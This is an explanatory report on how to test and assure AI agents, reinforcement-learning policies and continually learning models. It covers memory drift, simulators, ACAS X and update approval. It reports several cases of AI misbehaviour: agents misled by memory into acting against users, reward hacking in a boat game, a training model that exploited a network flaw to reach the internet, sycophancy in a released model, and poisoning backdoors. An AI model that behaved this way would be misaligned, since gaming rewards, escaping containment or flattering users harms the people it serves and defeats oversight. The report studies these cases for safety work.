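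In a separate experiment on another model, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, to improve its coding. The weights didn't change in either experiment. The table also shows the effect of a simple remedy for each. For memory, the group told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For the workflow, it added an instruction to pay attention to safety.

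| What changed | Outcome | Before | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The final workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and then combined them in one more step. That step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one if the request was malicious. Each experiment used one model and one set of requests, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents. The experiments do show that a safety test of the original agent can be badly out of date after its memory or workflow changes.

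Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and their ratings, and tested seven leading models on them. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good ratings before but went against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, no model made an unsafe choice. Because the group designed the memories to mislead, the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

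Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the group tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed, so a tester who stopped at round 50 would have missed the problem. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

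### Separating memory from other causes

An agent's behavior may worsen over time for reasons unrelated to its memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an agent process 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Its violations, such as leaks of private information, increased over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory. The emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

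To isolate the effect of memory, the group built up an agent's memory from a stream of ordinary office messages. Every 200 messages, it gave the agent the same 40 test requests and saved nothing from them to memory. It also gave these requests to the same model without memory. The group counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the stored text.

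The group tested eight memory designs without an attacker. On simulated messages from a medical practice and a university office, designs that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 30–50%, while a design that kept mainly recent messages stayed at about 10–20%. Violation rates generally still rose when the messages were shuffled, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

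In one example, the memory system summarised two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 as a range for European staff. When another employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that neither email supported.

The group chose test requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates are far higher than an office should expect. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The group also tested programming agents, which have access to passwords and files, and violations increased with memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 exposed login details in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on the other, but with only 20 test requests, that is a difference of about four requests.

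In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) put misleading entries in the memories of nine models. The models faced 108 sets of questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 sets of tasks that required tools. Each set had three rounds, and each response went into memory before the next round. In half the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. The table gives the nine models' average share of unsafe responses, calculated from their individual results.

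| Test | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | None | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Questions | Favours risk | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Tasks with tools | None | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Tasks with tools | Favours risk | 75% | 86% | 90% |

Runs without memory suggest that memory was not the main reason the agents did worse in the last two rows. On the tool tasks, the unsafe rates of the two models that Xie and colleagues tested without memory rose from 78% and 77% in the first round to 89% and 88% in the third. The later tasks were apparently harder to do safely, and memory added little. Memory mattered much more on the questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of first-round questions without memory and 67% with it.

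A developer can use the same design before release by filling an agent's memory with a realistic history, then testing the agent with several memory sizes against a version without memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that such evaluations also cover planted falsehoods, outdated entries and leaks of private information. It calls for explicit controls on what an agent stores, how long it keeps entries, when it retrieves them and how it deletes them.

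Clearing the memory after each session would bring the agent closer to the fixed function that the testers examined, but would remove much of the reason for having a memory. If the memory stays, each customer's agent builds up a different history. After a year, a thousand customers who started with identical agents could have a thousand that behave differently, even though the weights are still the same.

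## How can a policy trained by reinforcement learning be tested before deployment?

An agent with a memory affects its own later inputs through what it stores, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning affects them more directly, because each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. Even if developers freeze the policy before release, testers can't just run it on stored inputs and count the mistakes, as testers did with SMIRK's pedestrian detector. They can still measure a failure rate by testing whole runs, but this usually requires a simulator, and the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches the world.

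### States, actions, rewards and episodes

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random positions, before its energy runs out after 250 time steps.

At each step the vehicle is in a state, which includes everything that affects what can happen next. Its sensors take 48 readings of the state, and the policy turns them into an action, a speed for each of the two wheels. The simulator then calculates the next state and a reward. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for hitting the obstacle. An episode is one complete run, which ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, collides or reaches a time limit. The training algorithm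 runs hundreds of episodes and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

The policy chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and the world then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). Developers know π because they trained it, but they often don't know P.

When training ends, developers can freeze the policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching example, describes a policy that learns in a simulator, with rewards for goals such as keeping aircraft safely apart, and then stays fixed while it works on live traffic data. A frozen policy may still choose its actions partly at random, so testers may have to run the same situation several times.

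### Why recorded data are not enough

Recordings of careful drivers contain only the situations those drivers got into, but a policy's own actions can lead it into others. This is how the steering networks could pass tests on recorded images and then leave their lane in a simulator.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much this can matter for policies that learn to copy an expert. This is supervised learning, with the expert's action as the label for each state, but the result is also a reason for caution when testing any policy on data it did not generate. Let e be the average probability that the policy departs from the expert in states the expert reaches, and let an episode last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the policy meets only states that the expert might have met. After that, the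 data place no limit on how badly it does, so it may incur the full cost at every remaining step. A mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about e at each, and can add up to T to the total cost. The expected extra cost is therefore at most about eT².

If a car makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, and its first mistake takes it off the road for the rest of the journey, it spends an average of about 48 steps of a 1,000-step journey off the road. If it recovers within a step, the average is 0.1. Doubling the length of the journey nearly quadruples the first average but only doubles the second. A held-out test on the expert's journeys can measure the error rate e precisely without showing whether the car recovers from its mistakes.

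The bound describes the worst case, and many systems recover from their mistakes. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later proposed a training method that uses this ability to recover. The policy drives, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the method adds those examples to the training data. If mistakes are easy to correct, the total loss then grows roughly in proportion to T.

According to the National Academies, developers often collect data for reinforcement learning and control in two phases. People first operate the system by hand to record good examples, and early controllers then run it to add more varied ones. The variety helps training, but developers still have to test the final policy by letting it control the system.

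### Whole episodes as test cases

The test-set argument still works if each test case is a whole episode. Testers draw a starting situation at random from the conditions in which the policy will be used, let the policy run to the end, and score 1 for a failure, such as a collision, or 0 for a success. Separate episodes can be independent even though the steps within each one depend on one another. Testers also don't need to label each action, so they can record whether a car hit a pedestrian without knowing the correct brake pressure.

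The earlier formulas then apply. A margin of one percentage point requires about 18,450 episodes, and 3,000 episodes without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 episodes. If each episode has 1,000 steps, those 3,000 episodes contain 3 million decisions but still count as 3,000 cases. The test also needs situations in which the policy hasn't practised, such as new road layouts.

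Test episodes should also last as long as episodes in deployment. A policy that fails on average once in 10,000 steps completes about 99% of 100-step tests, but only about 37% of 10,000-step tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the kind and length of episodes in deployment, and it built new tests from the observed failures. Such tests check for known faults rather than estimate a failure rate.

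### The gap between simulator and world

A simulator can test a driving policy over thousands of episodes without hurting anyone, but the failure rate it measures may differ from the rate on real roads. Real tyres may grip less, real sensors may respond later and real pedestrians may behave differently. Training in the simulator can widen the gap, because it reinforces any action that works there. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the policy may learn to brake too late for a real road, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal the fault.

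OpenAI measured one such gap in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a robot hand turned a block to a series of requested positions. During training, OpenAI randomly varied the simulator's friction, masses and other properties so that the policy would tolerate errors in any of them. In simulation, the policy completed a median of 50 successive turns, the most that the test counted. On the real hand, its median was 13, while a policy trained without the random variation had a median of 0.

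If the simulator and the world produce different next states with a probability of at most d for every state and action, an episode of T steps differs between them with a probability of at most Td. The policy's failure rate in the world is therefore at most its simulated rate plus Td. For Td to be at most one percentage point over 1,000 steps, d must be at most 1 in 100,000. This bound is useless for most physical systems. A simulated car, for example, is almost always at least a fraction of a millimetre out of position, which puts d close to 1. Engineers then have to argue separately that small differences do not grow large during an episode.

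Testers can also run whole episodes from the same randomly chosen starting situations in the simulator and in reality, and check whether each pair ends in the same result. When a real run fails, either the simulated run fails too or the two results disagree. The real failure rate is therefore at most the simulated failure rate plus the disagreement rate. If 300 pairs show no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below 1% at 95% confidence.

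This saves a lot of work when failures are common. If a vehicle fails one mission in ten, measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 real missions without a simulator. It saves nothing when failures are rare, because 300 real missions without a failure would support the same 1% claim on their own. Millions of simulated episodes without a failure can't support a claim of one failure in a million unless the developers have other grounds for believing the simulator is that accurate, such as separate tests of its models of tyres, sensors and people.

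### Estimates from logged data

In medicine, a faithful simulator often doesn't exist, but hospitals have records of past treatment. Importance sampling uses episodes from an old policy to estimate how a new one would have done. Let b(a|s) be the probability that clinicians chose treatment a for a patient in state s. Each recorded episode i has an outcome Gᵢ, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death, and receives a weight

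wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)].

The estimate for the new policy is the average of wᵢGᵢ over the n recorded episodes, or (1/n)ΣwᵢGᵢ. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the treatment choices and of the patient's responses. The responses follow the same P whichever policy chooses the treatment, so their probabilities cancel when the episode's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the old one. The weights therefore turn an average over the old policy's episodes into an average over the new one's.

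The method needs records in which clinicians sometimes chose each treatment the new policy would choose. The records must also include whatever influenced those choices. If clinicians gave a drug mainly to patients who looked worse than their charts suggested, the drug will seem harmful.

Long episodes also make the estimate vary widely between datasets. Suppose that clinicians chose between two treatments by coin toss at each of 20 steps, and that the new policy always chooses the first. Each matching choice has a ratio of 1 ÷ ½ = 2, and any other choice has a ratio of 0. A patient whose treatment matches at every step gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and everyone else gets 0. Among 100,000 recorded patients, there is about a 9% chance that at least one matches throughout. The estimate is correct on average over many datasets, but for any one dataset it is usually zero and occasionally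 far too large.

Making the new policy more similar to the old one helps only when episodes are short. If the new policy chooses the first treatment 60% of the time instead of 50%, a set of recorded 20-step episodes provides about as much information as half as many episodes run under the new policy. With 200-step episodes, it takes about 2,500 recorded episodes to provide as much information as one run under the new policy.

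This problem arises in practice with the AI Clinician, the sepsis system from the AMLAS work, which recommends doses every four hours for up to 72 hours, or up to 18 decisions. Its developers, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, evaluated it in 2018 with a version of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps one huge weight from inflating the estimate, but it introduces bias, and the result can still depend on a handful of patients. Other versions combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, and they work well only if either the model or the estimated clinician probabilities are good. Logged data are therefore most useful for short episodes and for policies close to current practice.

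### High reward is not evidence of safety

A policy's total reward during training is not sufficient evidence that it does the task well. The reward is only the developers' attempt to express the task in numbers, and wherever the two differ, training will favor behavior that earns more reward.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a policy they trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. The policy found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. A test that measured only the score would have missed the policy's failure to finish the race.

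Total reward can also hide the failures that matter most, so testers need to count safety failures separately. In the delivery vehicle's reward, a collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone, so two policies with equal totals can have very different collision rates.

Counting collisions misses failures that nobody has listed. Imrie and colleagues suggest that the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads. Neither its reward nor its safety requirements rule this out, so testers also have to watch what the policy does.

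### Searches for failures

Random episodes can take years to produce a rare failure, so testers also search for failures deliberately. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of learned components, followed by more tests of the system and the aircraft. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed one method, adaptive stress testing, for aircraft collision avoidance in 2015.

A simulator normally draws its disturbances, such as sensor noise or a sudden turn by another aircraft, at random. Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to choose them instead. The search's score includes a bonus if the aircraft collide and a penalty that grows with the distance between them if they don't, so near misses guide the search towards collisions. The score also includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability,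 which steers the search towards the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. The search is itself reinforcement learning, with the system under test as part of the environment.

When a search finds a failure, engineers get a concrete sequence of events that they can replay and correct. They can't estimate how often the system fails from the share of failing runs, because that share depends on how good the search is. The probability of the sequence isn't enough either, because a sequence with a probability of one in a billion might be the only way to fail, or one of a million similar ways that together occur once in 1,000 episodes. If the search finds no failures, there may be none, or it may have missed them.

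Testers can estimate how often the policy fails by drawing disturbances from a distribution that makes failures more common, then reweighting the results with importance sampling. They know the probabilities under both the original and the altered distribution exactly, because they specified both. The estimate applies only to the simulator, and it varies widely from one set of samples to another if a few weights dominate.

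### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Engineers have applied most of these methods together to ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses rules that engineers wrote by working through scenarios. The FAA describes the ACAS X logic as "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". More precisely, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory computed it by dynamic programming, which solves the same kind of decision problem as reinforcement learning but uses a probability model written by people instead of trial and error.

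In the version for airliners, the state includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until they come close horizontally, and the last advice given. A near mid-air collision, when the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very high cost. Alerts and reversals of advice have small costs, so that the system doesn't alarm pilots needlessly. The computation works backwards from the end of an encounter. The cost Q of giving advice a in state s is

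Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) min Q(s′, a′),

where c is the immediate cost, the sum runs over possible next states, and the minimum is over the next piece of advice. The team stored the results in a table, and the aircraft's computer looks up the advice with the lowest cost. The table doesn't change in flight.

The advice is optimal only for the model of aircraft and pilots that the team assumed. To check the advice, the developers simulated large numbers of encounters drawn from a separate statistical model based on US radar records. They compared the rate of near collisions with ACAS X, TCAS and no system. This applies the test-set argument to episodes. Where the simulations showed poor behaviour, the developers adjusted the cost function and computed a new table. The FAA also flew a prototype. Adaptive stress testing found encounters in which a prototype still allowed near collisions.

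In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues formally proved in which positions each piece of advice is safe, given stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They compared these positions with the advice given by the version then under development and found cases where the two conflicted.

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, takes up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. This is supervised learning, because the table supplies a label for every entry, and testers can check the networks against all of them. That check doesn't cover the states between entries or small errors that build up over an encounter.

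Guy Katz and colleagues checked 45 of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). They proved some properties over whole ranges of inputs, found inputs that violated others, and sometimes ran out of time. These proofs covered single pieces of advice, but in 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer extended the method to complete encounters. They divided the states into small regions, bounded the network's output in each, and calculated every region the aircraft could reach next. For simplified systems modelled on ACAS X, they proved that no collision could occur as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. With looser limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

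The method works because a few numbers are enough to describe an encounter. The delivery vehicle has 48 sensor readings, and dividing each into just ten ranges would produce 10⁴⁸ regions, too many to check.

### A safety case for the delivery vehicle

For systems without such a compact description, Imrie and colleagues have adapted AMLAS, the York method for building safety cases, into AMLAS-RL. The largest change is in the data stage, which now produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of datasets. The usual data requirements now apply to the simulator, which should reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating environment and provide inputs like those of the deployed sensors. Training should visit the possible states in suitable proportions. Independent verifiers write the verification plan, which the developers don't see. The developers also record the reward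 function and the reasons for it, which helps them trace reward hacking, where a policy earns reward through unintended behaviour.

The vehicle has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of missions. After training, it went through four checks.

| Check | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
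| Developers' test, 1,000 episodes | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' random test, 500 episodes | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' test with starts close to the obstacle, 250 episodes | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle would have passed if it had faced only random tests, but it failed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data stage to revise the plans.

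The passing results are weaker evidence than they seem. With 1,000 episodes, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%, so it doesn't show that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. An average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones also doesn't show that each mission stays within 20, because half the missions could spend no time there and the other half about 32 steps.

The model checking is not fully independent of the tests. The verifiers reduced each state to the mission's status, the remaining energy and the distances to the obstacle and to unsafe zones. They estimated the probabilities of moving between these simplified states from 5,000 simulated episodes, and a program then calculated how missions would end. The result is therefore subject to sampling error and any faults in the simulator. The published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and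 hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest a misprint, but a model checker given these formulas would have checked the wrong property without detecting the mistake.

In the deployment stage, engineers log whole sequences of states and actions, because the cause of a crash may lie many steps earlier. They could then retrain the policy or add a shield, which replaces unsafe actions during operation. The example gives little evidence about the simulator gap, because the vehicle has no real counterpart. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot trained in simulation.

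### What Europe's draft guidance adds

The draft third issue of EASA's concept paper adds reinforcement learning. It requires developers to show that training data or scenarios are correct, complete and representative, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. A policy that learns in a simulator gets its scenarios from that simulator, so developers would have to justify the simulator much as AMLAS-RL requires.

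The draft also lets systems gather real-world evidence in "shadow operations". If the policy only makes suggestions while a person stays in control, the records will contain the states that the person's actions lead to. These records can reveal absurd suggestions and errors in the simulator's inputs, but not where the policy would have taken the aircraft, for the reason that Ross and Bagnell identified.

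According to the same post, EASA proposes to lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system clearly makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers of a learned policy could try to qualify for this reduction with a comparison like the one between ACAS X and TCAS.

### Training that can cause harm

In the training described so far, a bad action could cause only a simulated crash, but some training acts on real systems. A robot that fine-tunes its policy on a factory floor can injure someone long before release. AI companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models that run programs and use tools on real computers.

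On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a network configuration flaw to gain limited internet access. A check at release would have come too late, because the model was still in training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September but says training resumed on 1 October, which fits an incident on 20 September.

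A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy, which is how Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, applies the idea earlier in development. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power.

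The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* groups OpenAI's guidelines for safer training under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, have models from the current run attack the barriers that contain them, and keep records that nobody can alter. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

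Test results can play only a small part in such a case. Training changes the model with every update, so a test of one version doesn't measure the error rate of the next. The argument has to rest mainly on what the model can reach and how quickly people can stop it. Attacking the barriers, like stress testing, finds gaps but doesn't show how many remain. NDTV reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

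OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now uses safety cases and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before public release.

OpenAI has also used smaller runs as evidence about larger ones. In August, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved. Like a simulator, a small run only approximates the real conditions, and a more capable model may get past a barrier that stopped a weaker one.

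## What evidence is possible for a model that keeps learning in operation?

A model that keeps learning soon differs from the version testers examined, so the FAA expects assurance to address the learning itself. Developers can test each update before it takes effect, prove properties of the rule that produces the updates, or limit how much an update can change the model.

### How far an old test result carries over

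Suppose testers measured the error of a model f before release, and learning has since turned it into a different model, h. On any input where h is wrong, either f is wrong too or the two models give different answers. So

error(h) ≤ error(f) + disagreement(f, h),

where the last term is the share of inputs on which the models disagree. If f had a tested error of 0.1% and h disagrees with it on 2% of inputs, the old test guarantees only that h errs on at most 2.1%, which is 21 times the original figure.

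The bound is not overcautious. If each input has one correct answer, at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree, so the error of h is at least 2% minus 0.1%, or 1.9%. Changing many of a very accurate model's answers therefore makes it less accurate.

Testers can measure disagreement without labels by keeping a copy of f and running it and h on the same inputs. If the models agree on 3,000 randomly chosen recent inputs, they disagree on fewer than 0.1% of such inputs at 95% confidence. The inputs have to come from current conditions, because two detectors that agree on summer roads may disagree in snow. The tested error of f also depends on the conditions of the test, and it will often be out of date, since changed conditions are a common reason to keep learning. If f now errs on 5% of inputs, the bound for h rises to 7%.

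Labels are still needed to tell which model is better, but only for inputs on which the models' answers differ. Suppose models f and h disagree on 2,000 of 100,000 recent inputs. Experts label those 2,000 and find that h is right on 1,500, f is right on 300 and both are wrong on 200. In this sample, h's error rate is therefore 1.2 percentage points lower than f's. The comparison doesn't give either model's error rate, because both may be wrong on inputs where they agree.

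Testers should compare each version with the one they originally tested, because small changes can add up. If each update changes 0.1% of answers, the model may differ from the original on up to 10% of answers after 100 updates.

For a policy, the unit of comparison must again be the episode. An updated policy behaves like the old one until it first chooses a different action, so its failure rate is at most the old rate plus the share of the old policy's episodes that contain a disagreement. If the two policies disagree on 0.1% of steps, independently from step to step, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain a disagreement, and the old test provides almost no evidence about the new policy.

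### How continuing learning goes wrong

Training on new data can overwrite parameters that older skills depend on, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) measured how this changes safe behaviour in a small simulated world. A policy first learned to cross a frozen lake of 4 by 4 squares without falling into a hole. After further training on a second lake with holes in other places, it crossed that one every time. Back on the first lake, it fell into a hole in nine of ten repetitions of the experiment, even though its input included which lake it was on. It still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where a wrong move could lead into a hole.

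*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives forgetting as the reason the parameters of today's language models mostly stay fixed after release. It warns that a safe model that kept learning could lose its safety training by accident, or because malicious users supplied the data.

A small amount of corrupted data may be enough to compromise a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Adding 250 malicious documents to the training data made models of every size produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. These models were trained before release, when developers can still filter the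 data. Attackers can much more easily corrupt a system that learns from its users' messages.

A model that learns in operation can also reinforce its own errors. Correct answers are scarce in operation, so some systems adjust their parameters to become more confident in their own outputs, which makes a wrong answer more likely to recur. *RDumb* (Ori Press, Steffen Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on long streams of images whose distortions kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than the original model did without any learning. Simply resetting the model to its original parameters at regular intervals matched or beat the more elaborate methods. The customer-service agent that came to favour refunds went through a similar loop, but in its memory instead of its parameters.

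Freezing the model avoids all of this, but some researchers deny that it is the safe choice. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual because the world around a policy never stays still. On this view, a fixed policy will either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, which has its own risks. The paper also cites a large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety. The first part of the argument is sound, as the sepsis model's varying results showed. But the literature mostly shows that researchers can make learning safer, not that a system that learns in operation is safer than a fixed one retrained and retested every few months. That comparison depends on how fast conditions change and how good the evidence for each update can be.

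### Testing each update before it takes effect

A system can learn on a copy of its model and keep the old version in service until the copy passes a test. People then always use a fixed, tested model. This turns continuing learning into fast, automatic periodic retraining, and the test-set argument applies to each version.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built the test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is zero or less when the behaviour is acceptable, and a probability δ. The algorithm a, given random data D, must satisfy

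Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses the first part to select a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass a test on the second. It then uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate, with a tool such as Hoeffding's inequality. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

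Suppose a detector may miss at most 1% of pedestrians. A candidate that misses 3 of 500 in the safety test has a measured miss rate of 0.6%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about 1.5%, so the algorithm rejects it. A candidate that misses 30 of 5,000 has the same measured rate but passes, because its upper bound is about 0.8%.

The algorithm must be allowed to return no solution, because sometimes no algorithm could establish safety from the available data. An earlier report on the method, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), notes that the system can then keep its existing solution. This is safe only if that solution still suits the conditions. The report also notes that an algorithm that never finds a solution is trivially Seldonian, so designers have to judge the method by how often it finds a useful one.

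Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal. To count as safe, a new policy could not cause more low blood sugar than the old one. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it still found better policies with one to five months of data. The group also predicted university grades from entrance exams, using the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence. The confidence level is approximate because these versions assume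 that averages follow a normal distribution.

Both are demonstrations, and the group warns against using the resulting models as they are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), by other researchers, later applied the same test to language models that learn from human ratings.

Guarantees of this kind differ in what they limit, so developers should check the terms. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts Seldonian guarantees with conformal ones, which limit the expected loss. An expected loss of 1% is an average, so it could come from nine deployments with no loss and one that loses 10%. A Seldonian guarantee limits the chance of a bad deployment like that one, but it covers only models that the Seldonian algorithm itself returns, so it can't be used to control a model that another company trained.

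Passing a test is also evidence only about what the test measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that had done well in evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that its pre-release tests had not measured this tendency.

### Sharing the risk of error over many updates

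A 5% chance of approving a bad update may be acceptable for a single test, but over 20 independent tests of bad updates, the chance of approving at least one is 64%. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes an algorithm that repeatedly updates a marketing policy and limits the probability that each new policy falls below a chosen performance level. The limit applies to each update separately, so the total risk still grows with the number of updates.

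To keep the total risk within 5%, developers can divide the 5% among the updates. If they know there will be 100 updates, they can give each one 0.05%. If the updates may go on forever, they can give update t a fraction 6/(π²t²) of the 5%. These fractions add up to 1, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the total risk never exceeds 5%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of fresh labelled cases each test needs for a margin of one percentage point.

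| Update | Allowed chance of a misleading result | Fresh labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 21,000 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 44,000 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 67,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.0000030% | 90,000 |

The number of labelled cases needed for each test grows slowly, but the first 100 updates together need about 5.7 million. A system that updates itself every day would reach that total in just over three months.

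Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what happens without such a budget. They simulated automatic rules for approving updates to medical software. One rule compared each update with the original model, and another compared it with the latest approved version. Both allowed an update to be slightly worse in one respect if it was better in another. For example, ContaCT, a product that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, detected 87% of them when US regulators approved it. If each update may lose one percentage point against its predecessor, ten approved updates could lower that figure to 77%.

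The group calls this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple rules, but rules that budgeted for errors controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of data stayed the same, although changes in them are the main reason to keep learning.

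Reusing one test set saves labels but risks overfitting to it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written partly by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes limiting this risk by telling the developer only whether each update passed. The developer can then have seen two possible sets of results after one test, four after two tests, and so on. The models the developer might propose in T tests form a tree with 2^T − 1 branching points, and the error budget has to cover every one. For 100 updates and a one-point margin, this method takes about 365,000 labelled cases in total, far fewer than 5.7 million.

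Dividing the budget equally over the whole tree wastes much of it, because most branches never occur. The group's methods let developers assign more of the budget to the likely branches in advance. When an update passes, its share moves to later tests. The methods also account for how similar successive models are. In the group's experiments, they approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did, while controlling the rate of bad approvals. A reused test set still goes out of date as conditions change.

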